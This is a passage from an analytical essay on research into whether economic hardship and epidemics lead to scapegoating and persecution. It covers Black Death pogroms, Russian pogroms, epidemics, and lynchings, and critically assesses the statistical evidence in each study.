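where P is the probability of a persecution and M is the percentage of the town that died. A town that lost 20 percent of its people had a 65 percent chance of persecuting its Jews, and one that lost 60 percent had a 29 percent chance. The true pattern is probably a curve. The risk rose to about 80 percent where some 16 percent of the town had died, and fell steadily after that.

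Their explanation is economic complementarity, meaning that two groups are more productive together than apart. When the plague arrived, trade and credit collapsed. Anyone who could still lend money or pay taxes became more valuable to the survivors, so killing the local moneylenders cost the town more as the death toll rose. More deaths also meant more anger at the supposed culprits. Persecution depended on which grew faster, so anger could lead to attacks in a lightly hit town, while a devastated one could have too much to lose economically.

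A more mundane explanation may be that people in the worst-hit towns were too sick to riot. Jedwab and colleagues reply that a pogrom took little organising, and that the result hardly changes when they leave out towns where at least half the people died. People in the worst-hit towns may also have noticed that Jews were dying alongside them, and this explanation is harder to rule out.

### The well-poisoning accusation

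In September 1348, officials at the castle of Chillon, in what is now Switzerland, tortured Jews into confessing that they had caused the plague by poisoning wells. Letters carried news of the confessions to other towns, and the rumour spread along the Rhine. As with the Great Fire of London, people could blame someone else for the same disaster, and in Narbonne they accused beggars of poisoning the wells.

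That same month Pope Clement VI declared that Jews could not be the cause of the plague, because it was killing them too. By then 16 of the persecutions in the sample had already taken place, and another 42 followed.

Jedwab and colleagues tested whether the accusation mattered by adding interaction terms to their equation. In most towns, higher mortality reduced the risk of persecution. Near Chillon, near the ten towns that first received warning letters, and near the Rhine, it did not. However, an interaction of this kind shows how quickly the risk fell as deaths rose, which is easy to confuse with how high the risk was. Their published coefficients also allow a comparison of the risk itself, at the average mortality of 39 percent:

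| Type of town | Approximate difference in the chance of persecution, compared with other towns |
|---|---|
| Near the Rhine | 60 points higher |
| Near a pogrom of the First Crusade (1096) | 40 points higher |
| Near the towns first warned by letter | 30 points higher |
| Jews lent money there | 30 points higher |
| Near Chillon | 20 points higher |
| Near a major Christian financial centre | 50 points lower |
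| Hit by a cold spell in 1347–1350 | 50 points lower |

This comparison still supports the claim about the accusation, because towns where the rumour was strongest were more dangerous for Jews. It gives weaker support to the claim about complementarity. Where Jews lent money, the risk fell faster as mortality rose, as Jedwab and colleagues say, but it started 60 points higher. Moneylending towns became safer than others only when about three-quarters of the population had died, and few towns lost that many people. For most Jewish communities, being a middleman minority therefore went with more danger.

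Jedwab and colleagues' coefficients imply that none of the towns in the last two rows of the table persecuted its Jews. They found that higher mortality did not protect Jews near financial centres such as Florence and Venice, and took this to mean that Christian lenders could replace them there, but these towns had no risk of persecution for mortality to reduce. The towns hit by a cold spell had none either, so the results don't support the idea that cold and plague were especially dangerous together.

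All of these comparisons are fragile. "Near" means the closest tenth of the sample, about a dozen towns, and several of the groups overlap along the Rhine. The two sets of tests also cover 38 characteristics, so a few could look important by chance.

Timing is also a problem for the main result. The plague grew less deadly as it spread, so towns it reached late had fewer deaths, and they also had time to hear about Chillon. When Jedwab and colleagues controlled for whether the plague arrived after September 1348 and for each town's distance from the towns warned by letter, the effect of mortality fell from 0.009 to 0.005. It also fell to 0.005 when they controlled for a long list of other town characteristics, and was then barely distinguishable from zero. Heavier mortality probably reduced persecution, but perhaps by only half as much as the equation implies.

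### Too many rulers

In many of the towns along the Rhine, it was also unclear who was responsible for protecting Jews. The Rhineland belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, where the emperor claimed the right to tax Jews, but archbishops, bishops and self-governing "free cities" often disputed it. *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama, 2018) found that pogroms during the Black Death were more intense in places under these local authorities than in those the emperor governed.

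Suppose that protecting a Jewish community through a crisis costs 60, and that the community will later pay 100 in taxes. A ruler who collects all of the tax gains 40 by protecting it. If an emperor and an archbishop each expect to collect half, neither will pay for protection alone, because he would get back only 50. The emperor had an undisputed right to the taxes in Prague, his capital, and he did protect the Jews there.

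In an earlier version of the paper, Finley and Koyama (2016) tested this by reading every entry in a reference work on medieval German Jewish communities and rating the violence in each place from 1 to 5. Where authority was contested, pogroms were more intense by roughly a sixth to a quarter of this measure. The result held when they compared places within the same region and allowed for each community's wealth, earlier pogroms and the spread of the plague. That makes it less likely that the result only reflects something particular to the area around the Rhine. However, rating violence from short encyclopedia entries involves a good deal of judgement.

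A free city could have walls, a treasury and its own army and still leave its Jews undefended. Anderson and colleagues' index measures a different kind of weakness.

### From 1348 to the 1920s

Weather and plague might explain when towns attacked their Jews, but not why some towns seemed readier to do it than others. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), argue that this readiness could last for 600 years. German towns that had pogroms during the Black Death also had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party, more deportations after 1933, more attacks on synagogues, and more letters from residents to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

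Studies that connect events centuries apart are open to the objection that neighbouring towns resemble each other. In both the fourteenth century and the twentieth, such towns shared a religion, a dialect, trade routes and politics. If medieval pogroms clustered in certain regions because a rumour spread down a river, and Nazi support clustered by region for unrelated reasons, the two patterns could match closely by chance. An ordinary significance test treats every town as independent, so it would greatly overstate the evidence for a link.

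Many German towns had no Jews for long stretches of those six centuries, so their inhabitants would have had to hand down a hatred of people they had never met. They could have done this through stories told to children and through woodcuts degrading Jews, which were common in Germany until 1800.

Voigtländer and Voth found that the connection between 1348 and the 1920s was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, where newcomers would have diluted local traditions and merchants had reasons to get along with outsiders. Coincidence would not obviously produce this pattern, so some local persistence is plausible. But the correlation alone is not strong evidence that the beliefs of 1348 caused the violence of the 1920s.

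Evidence for inherited hatred is also mixed in the plague years. In Jedwab and colleagues' data, towns near a pogrom of 1096 were more dangerous for Jews 250 years later. But the relationship between plague mortality and persecution was no different in towns that had persecuted their own Jews at any time since 1300. If inherited hatred explained the pattern, this more recent violence should have mattered at least as much.

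### Blame, opportunism or failed protection?

The weather results are poor evidence that people blamed Jews, because they come from lists of expulsions and pogroms, not records of accusations. Most of the events were expulsions, usually ordered by a ruler or city council who could have been appeasing an angry population, getting rid of creditors or taking property. Cold seasons were more dangerous for Jews in weak states. This fits the explanation that those states failed to protect them, but it fits opportunism nearly as well, because weak states are also less able to stop theft.

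The plague is different because the accusation is on record and people acted on it. Some towns killed their Jews before the plague arrived. In the sample of 124, this probably happened in three towns and may have happened in two more. People in those towns were not taking out their grief on a convenient target, since the deaths had not begun, but those who believed that Jews were poisoning wells had a reason to act early. This supports Glick's view that the story itself can drive the violence, although a debtor could find the story useful without believing it.

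Jedwab and colleagues tried to separate religious belief from debt as motives for persecution by looking at the month in which the plague reached each town. Higher mortality did not make persecution less likely in towns infected in April or May, around Easter, when sermons dwelt on the death of Christ and the supposed guilt of the Jews. But farmers also borrowed in spring to buy seed and food, so a wish to escape their debts would produce the same result. October, when many loans fell due, looks like a better test of the debt explanation. Higher mortality did not make persecution less likely then either, but the coefficients imply that towns infected in October had hardly any persecutions, which one would not expect if debt motivated the attacks.

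In Strasbourg all three explanations apply. The city council wanted to protect the Jews, who were important to the local economy, and argued that nobody should kill them on hearsay. Artisans and nobles turned against the council, as did guild members who saw the Jews as competitors. They overthrew it, and one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. The accusation gave the council's opponents a cause and the guilds had something to gain, but the killing began only after the council had lost power.

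## Why did only some crop failures in the Russian Empire lead to pogroms?

In 1891, frost and drought caused the Russian Empire's worst crop failure since 1848, according to EBSCO's *Famine Strikes Russia*. *Famine of 1891-1892* reports that the famine affected between 14 and 20 million people and killed 375,000 to 400,000, mostly through disease. No wave of pogroms followed, but a more local crop failure in the south of the empire in 1880 and 1881 came just before the first great wave of attacks on Jews.

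*Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) attributes the difference to politics. All three waves of pogroms followed severe crop failures, but they also came during political turmoil. The first began after revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881. He had freed the serfs, and peasants feared that his successor would make them serfs again. The second, from 1903 to 1906, came during a lost war with Japan and the revolution of 1905. The third, from 1917 to 1921, came during two revolutions and a civil war, when, as the historian Surh notes, the state had collapsed completely. The crop failure of 1891 happened while the country was politically stable, and no wave of pogroms followed.

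The famine of 1891 is of limited use as a comparison because it mostly struck outside the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which Russian law confined most Jews. Harvard's *Map of Russia Showing the Districts Affected by the Famine* places the worst-hit provinces on the Volga, far to the east. In 1897 about 4.8 million Jews lived in the Pale and only 128,000 in the European provinces east of it. Most starving peasants in 1891 had no Jewish neighbours to attack. A fairer test compares crop failures within the Pale in calm and turbulent years.

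### Crop failures inside the Pale

Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale into 576 grid cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and recorded whether each cell had a pogrom in each year from 1800 to 1927. In an average year, a cell had about a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom.

"Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence: Anti-Jewish Pogroms in the Russian Empire" examines two kinds of economic shock. The first is a local crop failure, which the paper identifies by a spring among the hottest 5 percent for that grid cell, because such springs cut grain yields by about 20 percent. The second is a rise in grain prices, which happened across the whole Pale of Settlement when crops failed in the main grain-growing areas. The paper defines years of political turmoil as those with a violent succession, a lost war, an invasion, a general strike or a revolution, plus the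 year after.

In calm years, neither a local crop failure nor a rise in grain prices made pogroms noticeably more likely. During turmoil, a local crop failure added 2.9 percentage points to the chance of a pogrom, and a rise in grain prices added 3.8. Crop failures during turmoil were no more severe than those in calm years, judging by yields and prices.

This is a large interaction effect, since turmoil without high grain prices added only 0.9 percentage points. Even that figure is uncertain because it depends on one year, 1905, when many pogroms took place. In their main definition, Grosfeld and colleagues classify 1905 as a year of turmoil without high prices. If the effects of the previous crop failure lasted one year longer than they assumed, 1905 counts as a year with both, and the effect of turmoil alone falls almost to zero.

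The estimate for local crop failures is less secure because it is significant only at the 10 percent level and depends on a correction to the data. The temperature record shows nothing unusual in 1880–1882, although historians agree that harvests were terrible, so Grosfeld and colleagues counted a crop failure wherever the government sent emergency grain in those years. The correction is sensible, but they applied it only to the years around the first wave because their records of grain aid cover too short a period. In a version of the test that also accounts for Jewish occupations, removing the correction cuts the estimated effect of a crop failure during turmoil from 4.2 percentage points to about 1, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

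A bigger limitation is that the study contains few separate events. It has 73,728 observations, one for each cell in each year, and 385 of them include a pogrom. Grosfeld and colleagues' averages for the three waves imply that about 376 of those 385 fall in twelve years, leaving about nine for the other 116 years. The comparison of calm and turbulent times therefore rests on three waves, and 1881, 1905 and 1919 had many things in common besides bad harvests. The data show that crop failures in calm years did not set off waves of pogroms, but three waves are too few to show how dangerous hardship and turmoil are together in general.

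The comparisons between places are stronger, because within each wave some parts of the Pale had pogroms and others did not. Jews made up 92 percent of grain traders in the Pale and 37 percent of moneylenders, but these shares varied a lot from place to place. In a cell with a crop failure, high grain prices and political turmoil all at once, the predicted chance of a pogrom was zero if there were no Jewish moneylenders and the Jewish share of grain traders was the lowest in the data (17.6 percent). The chance rose to 12.5 percent if all the moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish.

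The share of Jews among moneylenders predicted pogroms after a local crop failure, when peasants could not repay their loans, while the share among grain traders predicted pogroms when prices were high, even where the local harvest had been fine. When Grosfeld and colleagues compared neighbouring cells that had the same shocks but differed in one of these shares, the gap was still between 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

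### Why lenders stopped waiting

Grosfeld and colleagues explain this pattern as the breakdown of a repeated game, in which two parties have a reason to treat each other well now so that they can keep dealing with each other later. Peasants borrowed at planting time and repaid after the harvest. When the harvest failed, lenders often postponed or forgave the debt, which in effect insured peasants against bad weather. Lenders did this because a ruined customer would never borrow again.

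Suppose a peasant cannot repay a loan (the figures here are invented). The lender can have a policeman seize goods worth 40 roubles, which ends the relationship, or he can let the debt go and keep a customer who brings in 10 roubles a year. If there is a 90 percent chance each year that the business will continue, the customer's future is worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90 roubles,

and the lender waits. If the chance drops to 50 percent, the same sum comes to 10 roubles, and he sends for the policeman.

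Political turmoil lowered the chance that lenders would be repaid later. A peasant might join the army or flee a war zone, the new tsar might bring back serfdom, or a revolutionary government might nationalise everything. Lenders then wanted their money at once, when a failed harvest had left peasants unable to pay. Grain traders, who sold on credit to townspeople and to peasants short of seed, also wanted immediate payment. On this account, borrowers turned to violence when they could neither pay nor negotiate.

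If this is right, being useful to the majority protects a minority only as long as both sides expect to keep doing business. Such usefulness may have saved some Jewish lenders during the Black Death.

Another result supports this account. Crop failures during political turmoil were less likely to lead to pogroms where peasants grew more wheat for sale, and these peasants probably had more reserves and less need to borrow. But Grosfeld and colleagues have no loan records. They infer from where and when the pogroms happened that lenders called in their debts, and other explanations could produce much the same pattern.

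### Does this rule out scapegoating?

Grosfeld and colleagues argue that if people blamed Jews for every misfortune, crop failures should have led to pogroms in calm years too, whatever the local Jews did for a living. A general prejudice against "unproductive" middlemen should also have endangered Jews who traded in other goods, but pogroms were not clearly more common where Jews dominated that trade. They also do not think turmoil mattered simply because the police had stopped working. The authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in the pogroms of 1881 and tried 2,359 of them, although in the second wave the police failed to stop some of the worst attacks.

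These are good arguments against the crudest version of the scapegoating hypothesis, but they are much weaker against Glick's version, in which people blame a group that seems able and willing to have caused the harm. When bread is expensive, people are more likely to suspect a grain trader than a cloth merchant. Historians cited by Grosfeld and colleagues report that peasants suspected Jews of paying too little for crops and charging too much interest on loans. But bad weather had made the grain scarce, so blaming the traders for the shortage would be scapegoating, and it would lead to attacks in the same places where the pogroms happened.

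The evidence on other merchants is also less clear than it sounds. When grain prices were high during turmoil, a pogrom was about 8 percentage points more likely where all grain traders were Jewish than where none were. For traders in non-agricultural goods, the estimated difference is about 4 points, but the margin of error includes both zero and 8.

Debt also does not easily explain who the victims were. The average cell had 7,645 Jews, of whom 15 were moneylenders and 323 were grain traders. A quarrel over loans might explain an attack on those 338 people, but the large pogroms had victims of all ages and many occupations. Some attackers no doubt just wanted to loot. Others must have held Jews responsible as a group, and Grosfeld and colleagues accept that many attackers justified the violence with the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes.

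Their results also suggest that older hostility mattered. During turmoil, pogroms were about 2 percentage points more likely in places where people had attacked Jews before 1800, and about 3 points more likely when grain prices were also high. That is roughly as large as the effect of a crop failure. The difference persists when they account for Jewish occupations, so the debt effect alone does not explain it.

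The most serious difficulty for the debt explanation is that turmoil also gave people a new accusation against Jews. After the tsar was assassinated in 1881, antisemitic circles spread a rumour that Jews had killed him. The study cannot separate the effect of this accusation from the effect of riskier loans. A better test would be whether peasants also attacked Christian lenders to whom they owed money, as the debt explanation predicts, but the data cover only attacks on Jews.

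Grosfeld and colleagues have therefore shown that hardship did not automatically produce blame. Blame could still have been important, and it probably helped determine who the victims were even where a debt started the violence.

### The month after the October Manifesto

The largest burst of pogroms in the second wave is hard to explain by debt, because it began and ended faster than harvests and debts change. On 30 October 1905, after a general strike, Tsar Nicholas II issued the October Manifesto, which promised a parliament and civil rights and ended centuries of absolute rule. *Violent Backlash to Political Reform* (Castañeda Dower, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 pogroms in October, 160 in November and 3 in December in a sample of 1,370 settlements with Jewish communities.

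Castañeda Dower and colleagues see the violence as a backlash by people who had lost out because of the reform. Many supporters of the monarchy believed that Jews had forced the tsar to grant it. Jews were prominent in the opposition and made up more than 30 percent of those arrested for political offences between 1903 and 1905. When Jews celebrated the Manifesto in the streets, monarchists attacked them. In Kyiv the attackers shouted, "There's your freedom, there's your constitution and revolution".

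Most Jews were not revolutionaries, but some were, which may have made the accusation against every Jewish shopkeeper in the Pale more believable than a pure invention. Antisemitic propaganda, circulated with the open or tacit support of officials, also reinforced it, as did false reports of Jewish desecrations, which spread quickly. During the war with Japan, there had already been rumours that Jews were helping the enemy. Jews had begun to organise armed self-defence after the pogroms of 1903, and some people took even this as proof of a plot to overthrow the state.

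Propaganda plausibly caused some of the violence, but the evidence is indirect. Pogroms increased more in settlements close to provincial capitals, where much of the propaganda was printed, and close to railways, which carried it. But the trains also carried attackers and accurate news of the Manifesto, and Castañeda Dower and colleagues had no measure of who had read or heard the propaganda.

The state's presence did not reduce pogroms either. Settlements with a police office had a larger increase in pogroms than those without one, and historians report that local police often joined in. Being closer to army troops made no difference.

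Castañeda Dower and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to classify the motives for 93 pogroms, based on detailed reports compiled by a Zionist organisation in Berlin. It classified 24 percent as purely political, 67 percent as both political and material, and only 3 percent as purely material. A researcher who read 21 of the reports classified more of them as purely political than GPT-4o had. Typically, local opponents responded violently to a demonstration in favour of the Manifesto, and then peasants arrived from nearby villages to loot.

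### Were larger Jewish communities safer?

Castañeda Dower and colleagues' main finding is that the risk of a pogrom rose less after the Manifesto in settlements where Jews made up a larger share of the population. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (about 26 percentage points), the monthly risk rose by about 0.2 percentage points less. That difference is more than a third of the average monthly risk, and nearly all of it arose in November.

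Pogroms increased less after the Manifesto in settlements with larger Jewish shares, partly because these settlements had slightly more pogroms than others before it. Combining the published estimates for before and after suggests that a settlement with a Jewish share one standard deviation higher had only about a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of a pogrom after the Manifesto, compared with an average of about 8 percent. The margin of error for the 0.8 point figure is unknown.

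Castañeda Dower and colleagues explain their finding with a model of conflict between two groups. A group that makes up a share n of the population expects to get n(1 + n)/2 from a fight, after subtracting the costs, where 1 means getting everything it wants. It attacks if this is more than it would get without fighting. Suppose non-Jews had 0.9 under the old regime and expected only 0.7 after the Manifesto (again, these values are invented). Where they are 90 percent of the population, they expect 0.9 × 1.9 / 2 = 0.86 from a fight. This is less than they had before the Manifesto but more than they expect after it, so they now attack. Where they are 60 percent, they expect only 0.48 from a fight, so they don't attack.

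This fits the evidence that Jews fought back. About 60 percent of the 93 reports mention organised self-defence, and in Zhitomir more Christians than Jews reportedly died. However, there are no comparable reports from places without pogroms, so nobody can check whether self-defence prevented any. The Bund, a Jewish socialist party, often organised self-defence, but the increase was no smaller in settlements where it had a branch. A simpler explanation for the pattern may be that a town where most people are Jewish has fewer people who might join a mob against Jews.

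Grosfeld and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since crop failures during turmoil were more likely to lead to pogroms in grid cells with more Jews. That link weakened once they accounted for moneylending, and the two studies also measure different things. A grid cell can contain many settlements, so one with more Jews had more places where a pogrom could happen. After the state collapsed in 1917, the size of the Jewish population mattered much more than it had in earlier waves of pogroms, while the effect of Jewish moneylending and grain trading stayed about the same. Grosfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse of law and order exposed Jews to more general violence, unrelated to disputes over debts.

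### Debt or politics?

In both explanations, turmoil makes the situation dangerous. In the economic one, it destroys the trust that let debtors and lenders get through a bad year, while in the political one, it creates people who have lost out and want someone to punish.

Castañeda Dower and colleagues checked whether debt could explain their results. Pogroms did not increase more after the Manifesto in districts where more of the moneylenders or grain traders were Jewish. The results were mixed when they let this relationship vary with each month's temperature and rainfall, but November weather is a poor guide to the harvest.

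This is fairly strong evidence that debt did not drive the surge of November 1905, but it does not refute Grosfeld and colleagues' findings for other pogroms. In their data for 1900 to 1912, Jewish moneylending again predicted pogroms, but not theft, murder or arson, when a local crop failure coincided with turmoil. By their measure, none of the main grain-growing areas had a crop failure in 1904 or 1905, so this result probably comes largely from other pogroms in the same wave. Their list of pogroms for these years is also less complete than the one Castañeda Dower and colleagues used.

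Both motives could also have driven the same pogrom. In Grosfeld and colleagues' account, a quarrel over money came first, and existing hatred could have widened it into an attack on all Jews. In the typical report from 1905, looting followed a political accusation. A peasant who brought a cart to carry off loot after the fighting had started may not have cared who was responsible for the Manifesto, but he would probably have stayed home if nobody had blamed the Jews for it.

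## How often does hardship pass without scapegoating?

Histories of persecution start from persecutions, so they are a poor guide to how often hardship leads to one. Suppose a historian lists twenty massacres and finds that fifteen happened during an epidemic or a famine. But if there were 1,000 epidemics and famines in the same period, only 1.5 percent of them came with a massacre. Chroniclers also had little reason to record that a town got through a famine without attacking anyone.

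The studies with yearly or five-yearly records also count towns where hardship passed without attacks. They found that attacks were rare even after years of cold growing seasons. The Russian famine of 1891 did not set off a wave of pogroms. No comparable records exist for epidemics, so historians have had to examine them one at a time.

### Epidemics without hatred

Samuel Cohn, a medieval historian at the University of Glasgow, has made the most ambitious attempt to answer this question. According to the Washington Examiner's *Do plagues make us hate*, he began after the *New York Times* turned down an article in which he said that epidemics more often led to compassion. The editors reminded him of what had happened to the Jews during the Black Death.

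Cohn summarises his findings in *Epidemics and the ‘other’*, published by Oxford University Press. He argues that scholars had generalised from the same few cases: the Black Death, syphilis in the 1490s, the cholera riots and AIDS in the United States. He searched a much wider range of sources, from antiquity to the present, and found that few epidemics led to hatred, violence or blame. Before the nineteenth century, almost every disease was mysterious and had no cure, and epidemics tended to bring people together.

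Cohn's best example is the influenza of 1918–20, which killed about 2 percent of the world's population. It came during a war, when nationalist hatred was already intense, yet he found no attacks on health workers and no blaming of outsiders. In El Paso, Texas, where anti-Mexican feeling was rising and the Ku Klux Klan was growing, women of all classes went into the worst-hit Mexican neighbourhoods to deliver food and nurse the sick. Yellow fever had similar effects in Philadelphia in 1793 and Memphis in 1878.

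Cohn's exceptions are also surprising, because few of them fit the usual pattern of a majority turning on a minority. When cholera reached Europe in the 1830s, the poor rioted. Crowds of up to 10,000 people, including Irish immigrants in English cities, destroyed hospitals and attacked health workers, whom they accused of inventing the disease to kill off the poor. Hovland and Sears' theory of displaced anger predicts that people will pick targets who cannot retaliate, but these rioters attacked people backed by the police and the army. Glick's theory fits these riots better, because doctors seemed able to poison people, and many of the poor thought they were willing to. In Britain, the public had recently followed the trial of two men charged with murdering sixteen people to supply an anatomist with bodies.

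With smallpox in the United States, the hatred went the other way. From the 1880s, mobs of farmers, merchants and other property owners attacked the sick and people they suspected of spreading the disease, including tramps, Black people and Chinese immigrants. A vaccine had existed for almost a century by then. In a 2016 lecture, *The Emotional Lives of Epidemics*, Cohn concluded that modernity strengthened the connection between disease and hate. We would expect the opposite if people look for culprits because they don't understand what is killing them.

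Cohn thinks the most important difference between epidemics is lethality, the share of sick people who die, rather than mortality, the share of the whole population who die. He also mentions disgusting symptoms, quick deaths and local conditions. These factors explain some of the contrast between cholera, which killed about half of those who caught it in the nineteenth century, and the 1918 influenza, which killed about 2.5 percent. They do not explain yellow fever, which could also kill up to half its victims, quickly and horribly.

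*Samuel K., Jr. Cohn, Epidemics* (Bresalier, 2020), a review of Cohn's book, praises its evidence but finds much less explanation of why reactions varied. Bresalier also objects that the book covers few diseases, leaving out malaria and tuberculosis, and that it mostly sorts epidemics by whether they led to blame or compassion. The objection to sorting them this way seems right to me as a general point about method only if one epidemic can produce both, and COVID-19 clearly did.

 

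VOA reports that Cohn counts COVID-19 among the "diseases of compassion" because so many people volunteered to help. But during the same pandemic, people of Asian descent faced beatings and threats in many countries, and Hindu mobs attacked Muslims in India.

### Counting the epidemics

In *Epidemics, pandemics, and social conflict*, Jedwab, Khan and colleagues (2021) sorted fourteen epidemics by how much scapegoating followed. They call the paper a theory-driven overview, so it is not a systematic review of every known outbreak.

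| Scapegoating | Epidemics | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | Black Death | Jews |
| | Cholera | Doctors, officials and the rich |
| | Smallpox in North America | The sick and the poor |
| | Plague in India, 1896–98 | Colonial officials and medical workers |
| | Ebola | Health workers and officials |
| Mild | Later outbreaks of plague in Europe | Alleged plague spreaders |
| | Syphilis | Prostitutes |
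| | Influenza, 1918–20 | Few cases |
| | HIV | Infected people, gay men, Haitians and others |
| None | Plagues of Athens, Antoninus, Cyprian and Justinian | |
| | Yellow fever in the United States | |

Nine out of fourteen is not a useful rate, because the cases differ so much in scale. "Cholera" covers a century of outbreaks in hundreds of cities, while the Plague of Athens was a single epidemic in one city. These are also famous epidemics, and some are famous because of the violence.

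Some of the classifications are doubtful too. In India, the British authorities forced the sick into camps, burned their belongings and razed hundreds of huts in poor parts of Bombay. People protested peacefully at first and rioted after the authorities ignored them. This was not scapegoating, because the protesters were angry at officials for things the officials had done.

The ancient cases are also uncertain, because the sources are thin. History Today's *Plague and Prejudice* points out that the only evidence of violence during the Plague of Athens is one tentative line in Thucydides. But such thin sources are equally poor evidence that there was none. During the Plague of Cyprian, people did blame Christians. Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, wrote an open letter answering a critic who held them responsible for war, famine and plague.

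Jedwab and colleagues suggest that scapegoating is more likely when an epidemic kills a smaller share of the population, has distressing symptoms and kills mostly children. They also think it is more likely when people partly understand the disease, when groups are already hostile to each other, and when the authorities encourage blame or lose public trust. Each condition is plausible, but with six conditions and only fourteen epidemics, some combination was almost bound to fit. The paper also relies heavily on Cohn's research, so it is not an independent check on his conclusions. Jedwab and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous test would need records of all outbreaks, and of social conflict before and after them.

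Economics Observatory's *How has the pandemic affected civil conflict around the world* cites research by Censolo and Morelli that linked 53 of 57 epidemics between the Black Death and 1920 to serious social disorder. Disorder is much broader than scapegoating, so this count doesn't necessarily contradict Cohn. Revolts were also common in those centuries with or without disease, so the count means little unless we know how many to expect in ordinary years.

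*Social Repercussions of Pandemics* compared periods with and without epidemics and found that unrest fell by about a fifth after epidemics. It suggests this was because people gathered less. So epidemics may have made mobs rarer without making people less inclined to blame others.

### Cotton prices and lynching

The best-known statistical evidence for the scapegoating hypothesis comes from the American South. The Tuskegee Institute documented 4,743 lynchings in the United States between 1882 and 1968, and nearly three-quarters of the victims were Black. In 1933 Arthur Raper noticed that lynchings rose when cotton prices fell. In 1940 Hovland and Sears confirmed the correlation for 1882 to 1930 and interpreted it as displaced anger. *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race relations, treated it as established.

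Alexander Mintz objected in 1946 that the relationship was much weaker after accounting for the long decline in lynching. Two quantities that both change steadily over fifty years will correlate even if neither affects the other. Social scientists kept citing the original result, and in 1987 three sociologists called it "a thesis too good to be false".

A year later, Joseph Hepworth and Stephen West seemed to restore the link between lynching and the economy. They removed the predictable part of each series and compared the unexpected changes in lynching with those in the Ayres index, an early attempt to track the national economy. The correlation was −0.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

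Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, reproduced this result and then changed one choice at a time:

| Version of the test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hepworth and West's version | −0.42 |
| Number of lynchings instead of its logarithm | −0.20 |
| Without the years 1921–1930 | −0.22 |
| Growth in national income per person instead of the Ayres index | −0.17 |
| Value of cotton per acre instead of the Ayres index | −0.20 |
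| Extended to 1938 | −0.13 |

The logarithm measures proportional changes, so a fall from 10 lynchings to 5 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 50. This gives the 1920s, when lynchings were relatively few, a large influence on the result. With only 49 years of data, a correlation of −0.2 is too weak to distinguish from zero, but also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

Green and colleagues put particular weight on the Great Depression, which lay just outside Hovland and Sears' data. Income per person fell by 8.5 percent between 1930 and 1931, and lynchings of Black people fell from 20 to 12. Income fell by another 15.4 percent the next year, and lynchings fell to 6. This is a serious failure for a theory that predicts more violence in a depression, but starting in 1930 makes the evidence against the theory look stronger than it is. The Tuskegee Institute counted only 7 such lynchings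 in 1929, so they nearly tripled in the first year of the Depression. They rose again to 24 in 1933, though all these counts are too small to settle much either way.

Green and colleagues also looked at hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995, when unemployment rose from 4.3 percent to 13 percent and then fell to 7 percent. They compared monthly unemployment with attacks on five groups zero to twelve months later. Four of the 65 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about three, and only two of the four linked higher unemployment to more attacks.

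Later researchers used local data, which should be better because a national average hides differences between ruined and prosperous counties. *Lynchings, Labour, and Cotton in the US South* (Christian, 2014) uses the world price of cotton, which no single county could affect. According to its abstract, quoted in *Is history is more or less bunk 2* (2015), a one-standard-deviation fall in that price was associated with 0.095 to 0.16 standard deviations more lynchings in a cotton-producing county. Legal executions of Black people did not follow the same pattern.

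This is the best evidence for a link between cotton prices and lynching, but Christian does not attribute the link to displaced anger. He argues that when low prices reduced the demand for labour, white workers used lynching to scare off Black competitors. Black workers did move away after lynchings, and white wages rose. That fits his explanation, although white workers could have benefited from the violence without having planned to.

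In *Saving lives one bale at a time*, Lombardi and Mriziq (2022) studied May rain instead, because heavy rain that month damages cotton. They found that each extra inch raised the chance of a lynching in the following year by 5 to 7 percentage points, in districts where the average chance was about 28 percent. However, they had only 199 observations, and a direct comparison of cotton yields with lynchings showed no link. A link appeared only when they isolated the part of each year's yield that May rain could predict. Those estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation fall in yields raised the chance of a lynching by 30 to 42 percentage points. An effect that large should have been visible in the direct comparison, so the rainfall result is probably exaggerated.

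Falling cotton prices probably led to somewhat more lynchings in cotton counties, at least in the late nineteenth century. The claim that national downturns drove lynching has not held up. Even the local link is weak evidence of scapegoating, because the mobs accused their victims of murder, rape or breaking the rules of segregation, not of lowering the price of cotton.

Green and colleagues think the correlation between economic hardship and lynching may be so fragile because Southern officials who defended lynching talked about the supposed immorality of Black people rather than blaming them for the economy. In election campaigns, by contrast, politicians do tell voters whom to blame for the economy, and Hovland and Sears' other example, voters punishing the party in power, has held up well in many countries. Anger also fades quickly, so it may not last long enough to produce organised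 violence unless someone keeps it alive. Green and colleagues offer these explanations as speculation, and neither of their datasets measures what politicians said.

### Tolerance in uncertain times

Violence is rare, so hostility could rise in bad times without showing up in records of attacks, but surveys can pick up smaller changes. *Coming Together or Coming Apart* (Berggren, Bergh and Nilsson, 2025) uses survey answers from about 227,000 people in 56 countries between 1990 and 2020. Interviewers showed them a list of groups and asked which they would not want as neighbours. About 80 percent did not object to Muslims, and about 83 percent did not object to Jews.

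Berggren and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found that people were more accepting of Muslims and Jews in more uncertain periods. When uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, acceptance was about 2 to 4 percentage points higher for Muslims and just under 2 points higher for Jews. Attitudes to unmarried couples, which they examined as a check, did not change with uncertainty.

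Their measure of uncertainty is how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's quarterly country reports. It is consistent across countries, but it doesn't measure hardship. The index tends to rise around elections, for example, and a country in a deep slump that everyone expects to continue could score low. It comes closer to measuring political turmoil, though most of its variation reflects events far milder than an assassination or a revolution.

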